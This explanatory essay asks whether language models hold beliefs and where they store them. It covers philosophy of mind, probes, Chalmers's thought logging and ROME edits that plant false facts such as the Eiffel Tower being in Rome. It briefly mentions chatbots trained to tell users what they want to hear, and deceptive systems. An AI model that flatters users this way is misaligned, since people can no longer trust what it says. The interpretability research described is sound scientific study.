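# Finding Where a Neural Network Stores Its Beliefs: The Right Representation Challenge

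## What it would take to find a belief inside a network

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The best known are language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Researchers can read every number inside such a network, but they mostly cannot say what the numbers mean. The field of interpretability tries to explain what networks do in terms people can follow. One branch looks for beliefs, meaning states, if any exist, that represent something as true and guide what the network does. Calling these states beliefs does not assume that the network is conscious.

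Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of France and the model answers "Paris". If the model has a belief about this, the belief existed before the answer and helped to produce it. The same belief would also help to produce other outputs, such as directions to the French parliament. The content of the belief is a proposition, a claim that can be true or false whatever language expresses it. The right representation challenge is to find the internal state that represents this proposition and to work out the encoding scheme, the rule that links the network's states to what they represent.

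Asking a model what it believes is not enough. A model that completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), may have learned only which words usually follow which. Economists can elicit people's honest beliefs by offering them bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that a language model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, copy any of the model's internal states, alter it, and run the model again from an identical start, which nobody can do with a person.

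### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the dominant design for language models, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "is" gains information from "capital" and "France". A small network then processes each token's vector separately.

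Each of these steps adds its result to the token's vector. A vector that enters a layer as *h* leaves as *h* + *a* + *m*, where *a* comes from attention and *m* from the small network. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) estimates that it holds over 10,000 numbers per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and "Paris" gets a high one.

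Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes any input and that stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes one particular input. Nothing in the prompt links France to Paris, so the link has to come from the weights. But when the model processes the question, something in the activations has to carry the link through to the output. The belief therefore has two possible locations, the weights and the activations.

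### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict one property from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. To test whether some internal state represents the subject's number, researchers collect many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, run the model on each, and save the activations from one layer. Then they train a probe to predict singular or plural from those activations alone.

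The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the products, and outputs "plural" if the total exceeds a threshold. The coefficients define a direction in the space of activations, and the total measures how far the activations lie along it. The researchers then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on, checking its outputs against the ground truth, an independent list of which subjects are singular.

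A high score shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it, since a network can carry information that never affects its output. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations, let the model finish its computation, and compare the results. Millière and Buckner report that in 2022 Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects.

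A model's mistakes allow a further check. Suppose it writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural" at that moment, and pushing the activation towards "singular" restores the right verb, the error probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject. This matters because a state must be capable of being wrong to count as a belief rather than only an effect of whatever caused it.

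### Inner sentences or dispositions

What a researcher should expect to find depends on what believing is, and philosophers disagree about that. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language, which philosophers often call Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* says that, on this view, a person believes that *p* exactly when they stand in the belief relation to a mental representation *S* that means that *p*. Standing in that relation means that *S* plays a certain role in the person's thinking, such as serving as a premise in reasoning and combining with desires to produce action. Philosophers customarily call this role the "belief box", so to believe that whales are mammals is to have the Mentalese sentence for it in the belief box.

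These inner sentences have reusable parts. The Mentalese word for whales also appears in other sentences, and a sentence's meaning depends on its parts and their arrangement, so "Ann helps Bob" differs in meaning from "Bob helps Ann". Fodor claimed that the mental state itself has this structure, so when someone believes *P and Q*, the state contains an item that means *P*.

Fodor limited the theory to beliefs that play a causal role in some episode of thinking, so it doesn't require an inner sentence for everything a person could be said to believe. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, for example, but hardly any of them had a sentence to that effect in their heads before the question came up. Daniel Dennett raised a related worry in a review of Fodor's book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The designer of a chess program had told Dennett that a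 rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was a good guide to how the program played, but nothing in the program amounted to that sentence. Fodor answered by distinguishing representations from the rules for handling them. The program explicitly represents board positions, but its play conforms to a rule about queens that it doesn't explicitly represent.

The answer is fair, but it limits what a search of a network can find. An explicit state is one that itself stands for a proposition. Some of what we would naturally call a network's beliefs may not correspond to any explicit state, and a search for one would then fail because no such state exists.

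The rival view, dispositionalism, holds that believing it is raining is nothing more than being disposed to act and speak in certain ways, such as taking an umbrella if one wants to stay dry. More liberal versions, such as those of Gilbert Ryle and Eric Schwitzgebel, add dispositions to think and feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls Fodor's view "deep" and dispositionalism "superficial", meaning that a dispositionalist can say someone believes something without committing to any particular state inside that person.

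Location is therefore a problem only for the representational view. A rubber band stretches because of its material, but no particular part of it holds the elasticity. A dispositionalist can likewise say that a language model believes Paris is the capital of France if it answers, plans and argues as a believer would over a wide range of prompts. The network as a whole explains this behavior, and no single state needs to correspond to the belief. Fodor's account implies that there is a particular representation, at least for beliefs that are having an effect, so it makes sense to look for it.

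Dispositions might be all there is to belief, but a standard objection to dispositionalism gives a reason to look inside a network anyway. A sycophant may behave in every way as if the president were wise while believing the opposite. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, which in Herrmann and Levinstein's words makes them better at "telling users what they want to hear". If a chatbot has beliefs at all, its outputs are therefore a poor guide to them. Its dispositions are also less steady than a person's. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Goldstein and Levinstein that models' outputs vary so much with the wording of a prompt that it is doubtful whether they have stable belief-like states. A dispositionalist has to count this variation as evidence against belief. On the representational view, it could also mean that a stable state exists but prompts interfere with how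 the model uses it, and finding out would require examining the network's internals.

### A code nobody wrote down

Even if Fodor's picture is right about some network, a researcher looking for a belief doesn't know in advance how the network represents it. An engineer who writes a chess program decides which bytes stand for which squares and can look this up later, but nobody decides what a language model's activations stand for. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, and the way the network encodes information is a by-product. A belief might be one number, a direction, a relation between the vectors of two tokens, or a pattern across several layers.

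The code need not resemble English either. Some philosophers accept inner representations but think they are maps rather than sentences. The arrangement of a map's parts matters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the negation of a map is not a map, so a mind with only maps would struggle to believe that something is *not* so. The question is unsettled even for brains. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini argues that the evidence rules out Fodor's classical version of the language of thought and best supports a nonclassical one.

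*Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (Dennett, 1975) is an early statement of the problem for brains. In a video talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett imagines a surgeon who has cracked the brain's code and uses it to give a patient the single false belief that they have an older brother living in Cleveland. The patient wakes up and reports the brother. Someone then asks for the brother's name. The patient might start inventing details, such as that he is called Alfonso and drives a taxi, which would mean the surgeon has installed something that generates many beliefs. But if the patient realises that there is no brother and wonders where the remark came from, the surgeon never installed a belief. Dennett concludes that beliefs come in systems and that the brain could not store them like a library of sentences.

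The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. For Fodor, a person believes an inner sentence only if it plays the belief role, so a defender can reply that the second surgeon wrote the sentence but didn't get it into the belief box. Both sides still agree that an inner sentence that doesn't play this role is not a belief. Likewise, a state that makes a model output "Paris" after one prompt and affects nothing else is not the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

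Checking a proposed decoding is also harder for beliefs than for grammar. Researchers who probe for plural subjects know which subjects are plural, but those who probe for beliefs can know that Paris is the capital of France without knowing whether the model believes it. They have to assume that the model gets easy questions right and fit their decoder to the true answers. If the model holds a false belief, a decoder that reads it correctly will look mistaken. There may be no evidence that could single out one decoding as correct.

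### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers connects this search to a puzzle that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. If we knew every physical fact about a man named Karl but nothing about his mind, how could we work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean? Nobody has all the physical facts about a human being, but researchers have nearly all the facts they could want about a neural network, including its structure, its weights and its activations at every step. They still lack a method for working out what the network believes from those facts.

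Chalmers proposes the goal of "thought logging", in which a system takes those facts as input and produces a running list of what the network believes, wants and supposes. In his toy example, the log for a chess player first records the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, with a subjective probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. It then records a new goal, to make that move, and finally the move itself.

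Every entry except the move pairs a proposition with an attitude towards it, and a log must record both to be useful. A researcher who learns only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system can't tell whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if the researcher knows the complete proposition, the attitude may still be unclear. A network that represents members of some group being refused loans might believe that this happens, or might have it as a goal.

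A full log could never end, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. One of Chalmers's remedies is to log only occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive but can become active. For example, a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, Chalmers places occurrent beliefs in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. On this view, the model's belief about Paris is in its weights before anyone types a question, and there may be an active judgement in the residual stream while the model processes the question.

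The division is helpful, but it leaves the role of the weights unclear. Activations change with the input, so a researcher can compare them across inputs and see what they vary with. The weights are the same for every input, so they can't be studied this way. Some of them may represent the fact about Paris. Or they may only produce the right activations when the question comes up, in which case the dispositional belief is a disposition in the dispositionalist's sense, with no stored sentence underlying it.

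What makes an activation stand for Paris, and not for France or for big cities in general? Philosophical theories of mental content mostly rely on one or both of two principles, which Chalmers calls information and use. According to the information principle, which probes test, a state represents whatever it correlates with, or whatever normally causes it, under the relevant conditions. For a network, these may be the conditions of its training. According to the use principle, a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. Interventions test this. For example, if amplifying some pattern makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

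Neither principle is enough on its own. The information principle works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle tends to allow several interpretations. The information principle also doesn't easily account for error. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state that flies cause and that bees sometimes cause too. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. The usual solution is to say that the state means what it has the function of detecting, where the function comes from evolution or, for a network, from training.

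None of this requires a language of thought, as Chalmers says explicitly. A network could have beliefs and goals without an architecture built around them, and we could write a thought log in English even if the states it records have nothing like the structure of English. We could therefore learn what a network believes from a working thought log and still not know the answer to Fodor's question of whether those beliefs are structured like sentences.

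Chalmers also suggests that readers who think it absurd to credit a program with beliefs can read the terms in a thinner, "generalized" sense that does not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to the more specific objection that a language model cannot track the truth because it only predicts the next token. They think this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth about some things because doing so helped them reproduce. Whether language models do the same is an empirical question.

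### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether an internal state, together with a decoder that reads it as "true" or "false", is belief-like. A candidate can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | A one-line test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | On settled facts the model ought to know, do the decoded verdicts match the truth? |
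| Coherence | Does the verdict flip when "not" enters the sentence, and hold steady when only the wording changes? |
| Uniformity | Does a decoder fitted to sentences about cities also work on sentences about numbers? |
| Use | If a researcher switches the state from "true" to "false", does the model act as though it believed the opposite? |

Accuracy is a requirement because beliefs can help explain why language models perform so well only if many of them are true, even though some may be false. It can only be tested on uncontroversial claims. "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" is unsuitable because there is no agreed answer to check against. But on uncontroversial claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, and a decoder could be detecting one of those instead. Probes that separate true from false statements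 have had this problem.

Coherence can be tested without an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should add up to one. A decoder should give the same answer for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and if it works on two sentences, it should also work on their conjunction. But coherence excludes too little. A decoder that tracked what is true in a consistent imaginary world would pass, and one that tracked the average Westerner's opinions would come close to passing.

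Uniformity is the least well justified of the four standards for belief. If a model marked truth along the same direction for every subject but reversed the sign for some of them, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two decoding schemes and rate the model as less uniform. They say their reason is practical, since a representation is of little use to researchers who must find it again for each topic. They grant that a model that tracked truth differently for different topics would in some sense still have beliefs. A model may fail this standard only because researchers' tools are crude, and it could pass once they have a better theory of where to look.

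Use comes closest to what most people mean by belief, and it is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Normally it picks the umbrella. A researcher then finds the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it from true towards false. If the model switches to the newspaper because it offers some protection, the state was functioning as a belief. Predicting the effect of such a change is easy for grammar, since making a plural subject singular should change "are" to "is", but for beliefs it depends on the model's goals. Accurate beliefs help both honest and deceptive systems, which will behave very differently when a researcher tampers with those beliefs.

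A state could meet all four standards and do no more than mark a sentence the model is processing as true or false. Researchers would still need to decode the proposition being marked. To show that it has sentence-like parts, they would have to find the states for Ann, Bob and helping, work out how the network links them, and then change who helps whom by altering the links but not the states themselves.

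## Whether each stored fact has a place of its own

A network that has learned many facts may store each one separately, so that a researcher could remove one without affecting the others. Or it may use the same weights to store all of them, so that no part of the network belongs to any one fact. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a tiny network of the second kind and argues that if human memory works like it, people have no beliefs. In 2022, computer scientists made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing one matrix of its weights, which looked like evidence that networks store facts separately.

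### What common sense asks of a belief

People explain one another's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory that could turn out to be false. They say it assumes that beliefs are discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time; that each belief has a meaning, which helps predict its effects; and that each can act as a cause on its own. They call these assumptions together propositional modularity.

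Their example of discreteness is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Henry could not have had this belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators, so discrete beliefs may still depend on one another. But given that background, he can lose this belief without losing any others.

Their argument depends mostly on the requirement that beliefs can act as separate causes. In their example, Inspector Clouseau knows that a butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other, or both.

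Many earlier models of memory give each fact its own place. In a semantic network, a design from around 1970, every proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting that node removes that one fact, and it makes sense to ask whether a particular memory search reached the node for "cats have paws".

### Sixteen propositions in seventy-three numbers

Ramsey and colleagues' first network, Network A, classifies simple claims about animals as true or false. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies the sixteen inputs by its own weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and turns the total into an activation. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. The network therefore stores everything it learns in 68 weights and 5 biases, a total of 73 numbers.

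Each input is a string of sixteen binary digits. The first eight encode the animal: 11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats and 11110000 for fish. The last eight encode what the animal is said to have, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The table lists the training propositions, with a dash where there was none.

| Feature | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
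| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | – | – | true |

The network learned by backpropagation, which compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for each true proposition and below 0.1 for each false one.

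A network without hidden units could not have learned this list. It could only add a score for the animal to a score for the feature and output "true" if the sum exceeded some threshold. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" are true, while "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have legs" are false. Both pairs contain the same two animals and the same two features, so their total scores would be equal, but the true pair would need a higher total. The hidden units therefore have to respond to combinations of animal and feature, and only four of them do this for all sixteen propositions.

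Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no state or part of Network A represents any particular proposition. Every answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each of these contributes to many answers. They argue that if the network says that dogs have fur, it makes no sense to ask whether its stored information about cats' paws played a causal role, whereas the equivalent question about Clouseau had an answer.

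They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two sets of weights differed in many places, and no identifiable difference corresponded to the extra fact. But training a network twice on the same propositions usually produces different weights if the starting weights differ, so the widespread differences between A and B don't show how widely B stores the added fact. A better test would be to try to change a single fact in one trained network.

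The published codes show that such a change is possible for the seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". The code for eggs begins with 11, while every other feature code begins with 00. For the other sixteen propositions, those two input units are always zero, so the eight weights connecting them to the four hidden units have no effect. A researcher could reset these weights so that the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have legs". Network B would then reject the claim about eggs and answer the other sixteen questions as before.

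"Dogs have fur" is different because its code equals the code for "Dogs have paws" plus the code for "Cats have fur" minus the code for "Cats have paws". Any change to the input weights that doesn't change the hidden units' totals for those three sentences also doesn't change them for "Dogs have fur". The claim that facts have no place of their own therefore looks right for most of what this network knows and wrong for one item. The difference comes from how the experimenters happened to code the inputs.

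### From shared storage to no beliefs

A theory can be mistaken about things that do exist. Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but Copernicus and Galileo did not show that his planets were unreal. Chemists did conclude that caloric, the fluid they had once identified with heat, does not exist, because nothing in the later theory resembled it closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues think that if memory works like Network A, beliefs don't exist either. They call this position eliminativism about beliefs, and they admit that deciding whether the things in a mistaken theory are real is a judgment call.

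Their thesis is conditional, and they don't claim that human memory works this way. It covers only networks that meet three conditions. Storage has to be widely distributed. No hidden unit can have a comfortable interpretation as a symbol, an idea they take from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. His *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) describes models whose units stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Finally, the network has to be a theory of thinking itself. If it only described the hardware on which thinking runs, there could still be discrete beliefs at a higher level, just as a word processor stores sentences on a chip that contains only voltages.

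They also make an argument about scientific categories. Psychologists expect people who believe that dogs have fur to have something in common that supports general laws. Philosophers call a term that can appear in such laws projectable. Countless different networks could judge correctly that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues say these networks share no feature that a theory of networks could describe. If so, "believes that dogs have fur" would not be projectable, which would make it a poor scientific term.

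### Replies to the 1990 argument

Some critics said a toy network with sixteen facts shows little about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism reports the objection that networks like this, in which activation flows only forward, cannot even explain short-term memory. Others said such networks can't go beyond what they were taught. In response, Ramsey and colleagues reported that Network A correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither was in its training set.

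Those two successes are less impressive given how the features are coded. The codes for features that dogs and cats have, such as fur and fleas, all contain at least four 1s, and the codes for the fish features in Network A's training set all contain exactly two. A network could answer all sixteen training questions and both new questions by counting the 1s in the feature's code and checking whether the animal is a fish. If Network A did something like this, "Dogs have fur" has no place of its own because one rule produces that answer and all the others.

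Another reply is that Network A might store its propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A computer may scatter the pieces of a sentence across its memory, which makes the sentence hard to locate by inspection, but an engineer could still erase it and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument against such a hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. But they thought critics had to show that it was likely and not merely possible.

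A network's activations are too short-lived to be its beliefs. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, but this pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. People can go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials for years without thinking about it. One could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions are inseparable because the same weights produce all of them, so one cannot say that the disposition concerning the hotel was at work and the one concerning the train was not.

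This answer also affects Chalmers's view that a network's active beliefs are in its activations and its dispositional beliefs are in its weights. That view explains how a belief can last, but it doesn't show that a stored belief can act as a cause separately from other stored beliefs. Whether a belief must be able to do so is part of the dispute.

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to show that beliefs can be separate causes without being stored in separate parts. His test is whether the same thing would have happened without the belief. If someone sees a car crash and phones for help, their belief about the crash was a cause because they wouldn't have called without it. Their belief that cats have fur was not a cause, since they would have called anyway. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), objects that this test fails when either of two beliefs would lead to the same result. Suppose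 Clouseau reached his conclusion from a belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no role.

Interpretability researchers face Stich's problem in practice. When they disable one part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensate, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper. The disabled part may therefore have contributed even if the output stays the same. A change in the output is still good evidence that the part contributed, and researchers who can follow intermediate activations have further evidence that Clark's test doesn't use.

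Ramsey and colleagues reason that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then every representation encoded in those same parts is active too. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, dispute this inference and offer a concrete network as a counterexample. If the counterexample works, one fact can have an effect while another does not, even when their storage overlaps.

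In 1995, Smolensky challenged the claim about scientific categories in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology: A Case for Belief*. He analysed networks like those of Ramsey and colleagues and argued that belief terms pick out something real in them. A network's 73 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a single point in a 73-dimensional space. Network A, Network B and every other network of this design that accepts "Dogs have fur" lie in the same region, made up of the points that give an output above 0.9 for that sentence. Defining this region takes only the weights, the biases and the input code, so the class of networks that accept the sentence is not arbitrary from the standpoint of network theory.

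A region of this kind gives the belief a definite condition in the weights but not a separate location, because the condition applies to all 73 numbers together. A network can meet the conditions for both the hotel and the train without there being a fact about which one it used. This reply is therefore stronger against the argument about categories than against the argument about causes.

Others question the inference that if folk psychology is wrong about beliefs, there are no beliefs. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate the everyday picture of middle-sized objects, yet nobody concludes that there are no tables. Stich himself had lost confidence in the inference by 1991. Whether "belief" refers to nothing, or to something that folk psychology describes badly, depends on how words refer. He had come to think that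 no theory of reference settles such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is therefore probably neither true nor false. A researcher can still ask whether a network stores its facts separately, whatever the answer implies about the word "belief".

### Beliefs without an exact inner content

The 1990 argument relies on the premise that folk psychology requires beliefs to be discrete inner states. Dennett's example of a chess program that got its queen out early, without containing any statement that it should, suggests a looser reading. On that reading, a description of what the program believes can be true because of how it plays. Network A would be a similar case if it judged animals by counting ones. Saying that it believes dogs have fur would predict its answers, although it would contain only a general rule.

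Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, goes further and argues that demanding an exact inner state is a mistake even when the believer is a person. His example in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) is the belief that there is beer in the fridge.

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) directly challenges the question about Clouseau with what he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. In his example, Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager, and that there is probably beer where her roommate usually puts it. Schwitzgebel varies nine such details in ten ways each, which gives a billion candidate beliefs. If beliefs are stored representations with exact contents, some precise subset of the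 billion caused her to get up. He thinks it absurd that a brain scanner could show that she acted on the belief about the door and not the one about the fridge.

One could reply that Cynthia has a single rich representation, something like an annotated map of the kitchen, and that all these sentences roughly describe it. Schwitzgebel answers that this gives up the idea that each belief has its own stored representation. A map that contains a triangle implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe that just by having the map. The map may also be too large to use all at once, in which case we would again have to ask which part was used.

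Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend representations against Schwitzgebel by surveying psychological phenomena that they say stored representations explain and dispositions do not. This is the right kind of reply because the issue is partly empirical. Schwitzgebel's argument works against anyone who expects one inner sentence for each English sentence, but it doesn't rule out coarser states. Cynthia's brain could have one state concerning the beer and another concerning the ketchup, even if no English sentence captures either exactly. Researchers could likewise find that a network stores two facts separately without being able to say precisely what each stored item means.

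### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

In 2022, Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov looked for separate facts in a real language model. Their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly concerns GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Chalmers lists their work among existing attempts to read propositions, not only concepts, out of a network.

Causal tracing uses three kinds of run on a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle".

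1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the activations for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the name again but put back one saved vector, for one token at one layer. The rest of the computation proceeds from there, and they measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

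Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which vectors carry enough information to recover the answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector near layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Vectors at the end of the prompt in late layers also had large effects, but this is less surprising because the model must have the answer there to produce it.

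To see which mechanism was responsible at the subject's last token, Meng and colleagues separately restored the contributions of attention and of the small networks called MLPs, over several neighboring layers at a time. Restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention only 1.6. The researchers inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its whole name, and that attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the sentence.

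However, tracing only manipulates activations, so it shows that information about Seattle is present at a certain point but not how it got there. The idea that the nearby weights store the fact is a hypothesis about that, and editing those weights was meant to test it.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Each MLP in GPT-2 XL has two matrices. The first expands a token's 1,600 numbers into a pattern of 6,400, and the second turns this pattern into 1,600 numbers that the model adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a memory, in which the 6,400-number pattern is a key and the output is the value stored under it.

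A memory with two weights shows how such a matrix can hold facts that share every weight. Suppose the weights are (2, 1) and the keys for two facts are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A fact is looked up by multiplying each weight by the matching number in the key and adding the results. The first key gives 2 + 1 = 3 and the second gives 2 − 1 = 1. Adding 1 to both weights makes them (3, 2), so the first key now gives 5 and the second still gives 1. The edit changed only one fact, even though both facts depend on both weights and both weights changed. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that this kind of hidden code would undermine their argument.

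The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, does the same thing on a larger scale. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it first computes the tower's key by running the model on several texts that mention the Eiffel Tower and averaging the 6,400-number pattern at the name's last token. It then searches for a new value, 1,600 numbers that make the model complete the location with "Rome" if the MLP outputs them at that token. The search penalizes values that change how the model categorizes the Eiffel Tower. Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that the tower's key retrieves the new value.

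Call the matrix *W*, the key *k* and the new value *v*. The edited matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ, where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k* / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

*v* − *Wk* is the difference between the value the researchers want and the one the matrix currently gives. The vector *u* determines how much of this correction each key receives. The tower's key receives all of it, because *u*ᵀ*k* = 1, and a key with no overlap with *u* receives none. *C* records how the keys of ordinary text overlap, and using it keeps the correction to those keys small. The added matrix has rank one, which means it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It can be specified with 8,000 numbers but can alter all of the roughly 10 million weights in *W*.

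The eight spare weights in Network B are a special case of this. "Fish have eggs" switches on two inputs that no other proposition uses, so an edit can change the network's response to it without affecting the others. In a language model the keys overlap, so ROME can only keep the side effects of an edit small.

Meng and colleagues tested the edits with false facts and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. By this measure, ROME succeeded on 100 percent of the edited prompts and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model still preferred the correct answer 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary further training on the new fact reduced this to 40.4 percent. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also change the model's answers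 about how to visit it, without moving other attractions to Rome, and ROME came reasonably close to this on these tests.

### Where the edits fail

The edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require two separate edits. This is because ROME attaches a new value to the subject's name, so a prompt that begins with the city never uses the edited key.

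This may reflect how the model stores facts rather than a defect in the method. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time, even though nobody had edited those facts. If models ordinarily store a one-way link from one name to another, then ROME changes something the model does store, but that link is not the proposition, since the proposition that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother is the same whichever name comes first.

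Some side effects suggest that the edited item is even cruder. In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a smaller GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When they mentioned the Louvre before an unrelated sentence about where Barack Obama was from, the model answered "Rome". The edit had installed something that behaved partly like a tendency to say "Rome" after "Louvre", since a belief that the Louvre is in Rome has no bearing on Obama's origins.

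Editing a fact also often fails to change the model's answers about what follows from it. Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test called MQuAKE, whose questions require the model to combine an edited fact with others. For example, after an edit that changes who the British prime minister is, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Editing methods that did well on the edited facts did very badly on these questions. An occasional failure would not rule out a belief, since, as Ramsey and colleagues note, a person can believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom. Failure on most of the questions is harder to reconcile with the model believing the edited fact.

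The success across different wordings is also less secure than the early scores implied. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues tested several editing methods, including ROME, on ordinary questions and had the models write out their answers. Success fell to 38.5 percent, from about 96 percent in earlier evaluations, mainly because many earlier tests had fed the models the correct answer word by word while scoring them. ROME's original test is also lenient, because an edited model can give "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" and still write something else.

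### Tracing and editing come apart

Even a perfect edit would not show that the fact had been stored where the edit was made. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun traced individual facts, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and then edited the same facts at different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect.

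The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero, and edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little. The layer an edit targeted predicted its success far better than the tracing result for that fact. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Tracing had some predictive value in one variant, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

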